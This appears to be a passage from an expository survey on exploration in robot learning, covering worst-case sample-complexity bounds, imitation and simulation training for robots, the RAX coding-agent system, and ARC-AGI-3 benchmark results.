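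Random rewards make the task even longer. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) gives each sequence of actions its own chance of reward, which is slightly higher for the right sequence than for the rest. Two actions at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences. If the right sequence is rewarded 60% of the time and every other sequence 40%, any learning method needs roughly 100 million trials, ignoring constant factors.

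For comparison, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the minimum number of trials when the agent can see the state. This minimum grows as the number of states times the number of actions times the cube of the number of steps. Doubling a task from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the minimum by eight, whereas the number of codes for a two-button lock rises from about a million to about a trillion. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) explains why this formula does not apply to the hidden lock. A version that showed its state would typically need a separate state for every sequence of actions. The hidden version needs only a few states for each step but still takes an enormous number of trials to open.

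Curiosity wouldn't help, because every wrong code gets the same result. Baranes and Oudeyer's measure of interest would be zero everywhere until the lock opened by chance. But if the keypad clicked after each correct digit, the robot could find the eight digits one at a time, in at most 80 tries instead of up to 100 million. A perception-action loop can remove an explosion when it provides this kind of feedback on each part of the solution.

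A camera can't replace the feedback from a click if the robot can't interpret what it sees. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lock in which each state produces observations from an enormous set that the learner doesn't know in advance. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't tell which ones mean that it is on the right track, and it still needs exponentially many trials. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies a lock whose code repeats in block after block. Even if the learner can start partway through, the number of trials grows exponentially with the length of the code.

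*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) examines a lock that gives weaker clues. Later observations reveal something about the hidden state, so the agent doesn't have to guess the whole code. Many household tasks are probably closer to this than to the silent keypad. A robot can feel whether a key has gone in or whether a jar lid is starting to loosen.

### What the proofs say about ordinary environments

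Like Bylander's and Reif's results, these proofs concern the worst case and don't establish how often hard cases occur. Their hard cases include an environment that encodes a logic puzzle and a door with a secret eight-digit code. Kitchens aren't normally like that, so the proofs don't show that exploration will fail in one.

A kitchen can still be hard even though it isn't the worst case. Chapman saw every reason to expect useful structure in everyday activity, but he demonstrated it only for stacking blocks. A researcher who claims that a method avoids the explosion should say which regularity it depends on and check that the robot's surroundings have it. Here are the regularities that some of the methods depend on, each with a case in which it is missing.

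| Method | What it relies on | A case where this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running on springy legs | Each step shrinks the error from the last | Large steps that need a particular sequence of hops |
| Sampling random postures | Much of the free space is visible from most points | A narrow passage |
| Goal babbling | Similar postures put the hand in similar places | A latch that suddenly catches |
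| Blockhead's markers | Most details don't affect the next move | A logic puzzle in which every choice matters |
| Adapting layers of behaviour | A few features determine the right action | Surroundings in which many features matter |
| Searching compact patches of an image | The parts of an object are close together | A constellation |
| Learning from rewards | Partial success is noticeable | A silent combination lock |

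Researchers have begun to work out in advance which tasks have enough structure for a compact policy. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023), Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues asked how large a neural network must be to choose the next action directly from the current state and a goal. They sorted planning problems into three classes by how the network's width and depth must grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan. This is a more useful form of the question that Ginsberg and Schoppers debated, because it separates tasks that have compact policies from tasks that don't.

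Gomila and Müller's remedy is therefore incomplete as they stated it. Exploration can remove an explosion when feedback lets the robot solve a task in parts, but the loop between sensing and acting doesn't guarantee such feedback. Bryson (2001) argued in *Intelligence by Design* that an agent with limited resources is likely to succeed in a search only if something has already biased it towards the right answer, and that in artificial agents this bias comes mainly from engineering. In the experiments on exploration, people chose the home posture, the range of goals or the reward before the robot first moved.

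## Is exploration needed if robots can learn from demonstrations and simulation?

People can give a robot far more help than a home posture or a reward by guiding its arms through a whole task or letting it practise in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Robots that learn in these ways may never need to explore the real world. They have more trouble when the world differs from the demonstrations or the simulator, and experiments from 2026 suggest that a few dozen trials on the task itself can then help a great deal.

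### Copying human-guided movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and returns commands for a robot. Its builders usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. The model learns which commands people gave in similar scenes. It doesn't have to search for a route, grasp or posture, because the person has already chosen them.

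Most current models predict an action chunk, which *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) defines as a sequence of future actions produced together. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model that predicts 16 actions at a time for a simulated arm. Each action has seven numbers (three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper), so a chunk has 112 numbers. If each number could take ten values, there would be 10¹¹² possible chunks, but the model generates a chunk in four steps.

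It does this by flow matching. During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of random numbers ε, and mixes them:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the demonstration. The model takes the mixture, the images and the robot's state, and learns to predict A − ε, the change from the noise to the demonstration. To act, it starts with new noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the change it predicts. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at −0.4 and the model predicts a change of 1.2. If the prediction stays the same, four quarter steps take the number to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

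The random start helps with the averaging problem that goal babbling also had to solve. If half the demonstrators reach round a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average movement hits the bottle. By starting from different noise, the model can produce either route. Other models, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), divide commands into discrete levels and predict them as tokens, the units in which language models produce text.

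Learning from demonstrations takes many samples, which people have to record. The training data for *CogACT2* (2026) included 946,507 episodes from a single collection, totaling 2,376 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to record that much, even without failed attempts.

### What happens when objects swap places?

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as putting two cans in a basket. A variant called LIBERO-Pro keeps the same tasks but swaps the positions of objects. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the success rates of models that had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task.

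| Model | Original positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 42.3% |

In the can task, the swap moved the cans by 15 and 32 centimetres, so a model that repeated the demonstrated movements would miss them by those distances. The models had evidently learned where to move, but not enough about the objects they were moving towards.

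More varied training may help. According to *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), π0.5 improves on π0 by training on a mixture of different kinds of data, and it did better after the swap. VPP2, which did best, also learns to predict how the scene will change. But demonstrators can't record every arrangement. Six objects that can stand in any of ten places have 151,200 arrangements. A model can manage with 50 demonstrations only if it generalises from them, which requires learning which differences between scenes matter. Imitation therefore removes the need to search for a movement, but a version of the relevance problem remains.

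### Practising in simulation

A simulated robot can make its own mistakes, and many copies can practise at once. *UniTracker* (2025) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The researchers fixed the wrists, which left 23 joints to control.

Reference motions narrow the choice of postures. They are recordings of human movement that a program has fitted to the robot's body. The controller sets 23 target angles at a time, and a simpler controller underneath pushes each joint towards its target. A reinforcement learning program then adjusts the main controller to earn more reward for staying close to the reference. *HuMiT* (2026), which describes another humanoid controller, gives the tracking part of the reward as:

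r = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−eᵢ/δᵢ²)

Each eᵢ is an error, such as the distance between a body part and where it should be. δᵢ sets how much error the reward tolerates, and wᵢ is a weight, which is 2.0 for the positions of body parts. When eᵢ/δᵢ² is 2, a body-position term adds 0.27 to the reward. It adds 1.21 when the ratio falls to 0.5, and 2 when the match is perfect. The robot gets credit for each improvement, like someone guessing a code on a keypad that clicks after every correct digit.

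Reference motions also let training begin in the middle of a movement, which *InterReal* (2026) says makes exploration easier. A robot that always started a dance from the beginning and fell within three seconds would never practise the rest. Accurate references reduce the designer's work as well. *OmniRetarget* (2025) used only five reward terms, whereas earlier projects had added many others, such as one for how long the feet stayed in the air, to make up for errors in the recordings.

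Simulation can give a controller far more practice than a real robot could get. *MimicAll* (2026) trained one controller on 4,096 simulated bodies from 16 families of humanoid. Fitting 64 recordings to every body produced 2.93 billion frames of reference motion, or about 715,000 per body. Even if the simulated robots moved no faster than real ones, together they would get 170 days of practice in an hour. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports controllers for the G1 that learned to walk in 15 minutes. Another of its controllers, trained to follow reference motions, made the real robot dance for more than two minutes.

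No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so researchers vary the simulation at random. *HuMiT* varied pushes, friction, body-part masses and motor strength, among other things. Six such properties with three levels each have 729 combinations. Trying each for ten seconds would take one real robot about two hours, while 4,096 simulated robots could try them all in ten seconds.

Nearly all the samples in this approach come from the simulator, and the computer does most of the search. But people still supply the movements. A human dancer has already chosen when each foot touches the floor, so the program avoids a hard part of humanoid planning, choosing a sequence of contacts. A tracking controller follows a movement but doesn't decide which movement suits the situation, and it may be able to follow only a few. *OmniRetarget* needed a separate controller for each recorded climb onto a platform.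 Somebody also has to build the simulator. That is manageable for a robot walking on a floor, but a household robot might also need accurate models of latches, wet cloths and jar lids.

### A robot that writes its own programs

RAX, which Huang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, explores the task itself. It puts a coding agent in control of a robot. The agent is a language model that can write and run programs, either Claude Opus 5.5 or a GPT-6 model, and its weights never change. What it learns goes into notes and Python code, in four stages:

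1. The agent attempts the task by sending individual commands and checking the results.
2. After succeeding, it writes a program that measures the scene, plans the movements, carries them out and checks each step.
3. It runs the program on new layouts, steps in when something goes wrong, and corrects the code.
4. It freezes a copy, rehearses it without intervening, and submits it.

Each attempt or rehearsal uses one episode from a fixed budget. In most of the tests, the submitted program then runs on its own in scenes the agent has never seen.

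The agent starts with a lot of help. The language model has learned from pretraining what toasters and drawers are for and how to write code for geometry. Engineers provide controllers that turn target positions into motor forces. For most robots, they also provide a kinematic model, which gives the position of the hand for any set of joint angles. Some robots also come with a motion planner. The agent receives written guidance on how to work, and usually pictures of the finished task.

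On HumanoidArena, a benchmark that uses the G1, the agent also gets SONIC, a learned controller that tracks reference motions much as UniTracker does, and three demonstrations of each task. The humanoid results therefore depend on imitation and earlier training as well as exploration.

The table compares RAX with the strongest earlier model on each of five simulation benchmarks. Some benchmarks give partial credit, so not all the scores are success rates.

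| Benchmark | Robot and number of tasks | RAX | Strongest earlier model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Two arms, 7 tasks | 78.3% | 24.9% | 53.4 |
| DexJoCo | Two arms with many-jointed hands, 5 tasks | 94.3% | 48.8% | 45.5 |
| LIBERO-Pro | One arm, 40 tasks with swapped objects | 84.4% | 42.3% | 42.1 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Wheeled household robot, 6 tasks | 46.5% | 8.2% | 38.3 |
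| HumanoidArena | Humanoid, 7 tasks | 89.8% | 81.9% | 7.9 |

The average difference is 37.4 percentage points, but Huang and colleagues made two choices that enlarge it. They left out DexJoCo's six easier one-armed tasks, and on LIBERO-Pro they compared RAX with VPP2 instead of ASPIRE, another coding agent, which had scored 63.2%. Including all the DexJoCo tasks and comparing RAX with ASPIRE on LIBERO-Pro reduces the average difference to about 30 points. On three BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, the agent also received reports on how its program had done in the other nine test scenes, which gave it information about the test set.

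Even 30 points would be a large improvement, but exploration isn't the only possible cause. Most vision-language-action models use ordinary colour images, whereas RAX also measures distances with depth cameras. In four matched comparisons on RoboDojo, removing the depth measurements reduced RAX's average score from 31.1% to 13.8%.

### How much does exploring help?

Changing the number of episodes is a better test, because the robot and its equipment stay the same. The table gives average success rates over all eleven DexJoCo tasks and all seven HumanoidArena tasks.

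| Episodes allowed | DexJoCo | HumanoidArena |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 86.9% | 65.5% |
| 16 | 91.3% | 71.2% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 80.7% |

More exploration clearly helped on average, but success didn't rise on every task. With one session per task and budget, success on a two-armed assembly task was 96% after 16 episodes and 72% after 32. On RoboDojo, success at hanging up mugs stayed between 33% and 39% with 16, 32 or 64 episodes. A larger budget also gives the agent more time to reason and rewrite its code, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more trials from that of more computation.

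On LIBERO-Pro, a few extra trials helped an agent adapt to a changed scene. Programs it had developed with objects in their original places still succeeded 76.0% of the time after the objects' positions were swapped, mainly because the programs measured each position again. Allowing up to five more episodes, which the agent used on only five of the 40 tasks, raised the average success rate to 84.4%.

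In one of those tasks, the swap had put a cabinet on the other side of the table, facing the opposite way, and the program failed in all 50 test scenes. After the agent added 36 lines that mirrored the coordinates, the program succeeded in all 50. The agent didn't have to search for new movements because the old ones worked once they were mirrored. In a task with a mug and a microwave, however, four more episodes raised success only from 0% to 2%.

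Demonstrations remained useful to an agent that could explore. When Huang and colleagues removed the recorded commands from the three HumanoidArena demonstrations but kept the images, average success fell from 89.8% to 81.9%, despite a larger exploration budget. The drop was largest in tasks that needed sustained walking or whole-body contact. A recorded step gives the agent a movement pattern that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

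### Feeling for a hole

On a real robot arm, the agent had to put steel pegs into holes in a transparent plastic board. The tightest holes it attempted left a gap of 0.1 millimetres, and the depth camera on the wrist was unreliable at close range. Testing every position in a one-centimetre square at intervals of 0.1 millimetres would take about 10,000 attempts, without counting different peg angles.

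The agent used touch to narrow the search. It closed the gripper and lowered it in steps of 1.5 millimetres until the force sensor registered contact. It touched the table in three places and found that the surface rose 3.4 millimetres for every 10 centimetres in one direction. It then located one hole by touch and compared the result with the camera's estimate, which was wrong by 6.4 millimetres in one direction and 0.8 in the other. Because the same error affected the other holes, the agent could apply one correction to all of them, and the next peg went in on the first probe.

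This is active perception on a real task, and the agent eventually seated all three pegs in the tightest row it tried. The instructions for this task told the agent to probe using force, although Huang and colleagues describe active perception as emerging naturally. A person also supervised and gave advice, and the agent never produced a program that could do the task unattended.

The agent also explored its own body. For a DexJoCo task with two hands with 16 joints each, it received no model of the hands, so it moved individual joints and watched the fingertips through the wrist cameras. Its estimate of the thumb's position was within 1.1 millimetres of the official model. Its estimate for the index finger was off by 27 millimetres, but the program still succeeded in all 150 test scenes with the resulting grasp. As in goal babbling, the agent only needed a grasp that worked, so it could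 ignore most of the alternatives.

RAX uses a lot of computation to keep the number of samples low. Model fees for all the experiments came to more than $100,000. When the agent first put a banana in an air fryer, it spent 72 minutes on computation and 3 minutes moving the arm. The program it wrote afterwards needed 18 seconds of computation. Schoppers defended the same approach in universal plans, which do the search once and store the result. RAX's programs differ in that they can stop and call the agent in situations they don't cover.

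### Learning the rules of an unknown game

A language model may already know how an air fryer works, so RAX doesn't show how well an agent can learn unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of that ability that uses specially invented games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. There are about 69 billion possible sequences of three clicks on the grid. The designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

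The scoring penalises wasted trials. To score each completed level, the number of actions a person needed is divided by the number the agent needed, and the result is squared, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The full benchmark also stops frontier models once they have taken five times as many actions as a person on a level. In an earlier preview, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

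People could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but in March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that the best verified score was only 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on the adapted setup, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

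The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long records so that they still fit. The games and the model's weights were the same in both setups, so the gap suggests that remembering the results of earlier trials can matter as much as choosing good trials. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an older model.

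Successful agents also turn their observations into rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking each game's state. Zeng and colleagues built an agent that explicitly writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and then uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the method scored about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a smaller open model that tests guesses with short batches of actions and records confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

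Once an agent has the correct rules, it can test a plan without making a move in the game, so it needs fewer moves but uses more computation for search. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The computation for its best standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games.

The games suit this method because they wait for the player's next move and their rules draw on ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics. Some also have an undo button. A robot's trials are slower and harder to reverse. While RAX's agent was learning to use the air fryer, the arm's elbow hit one camera, and the collision moved another so far that the agent stopped using it.
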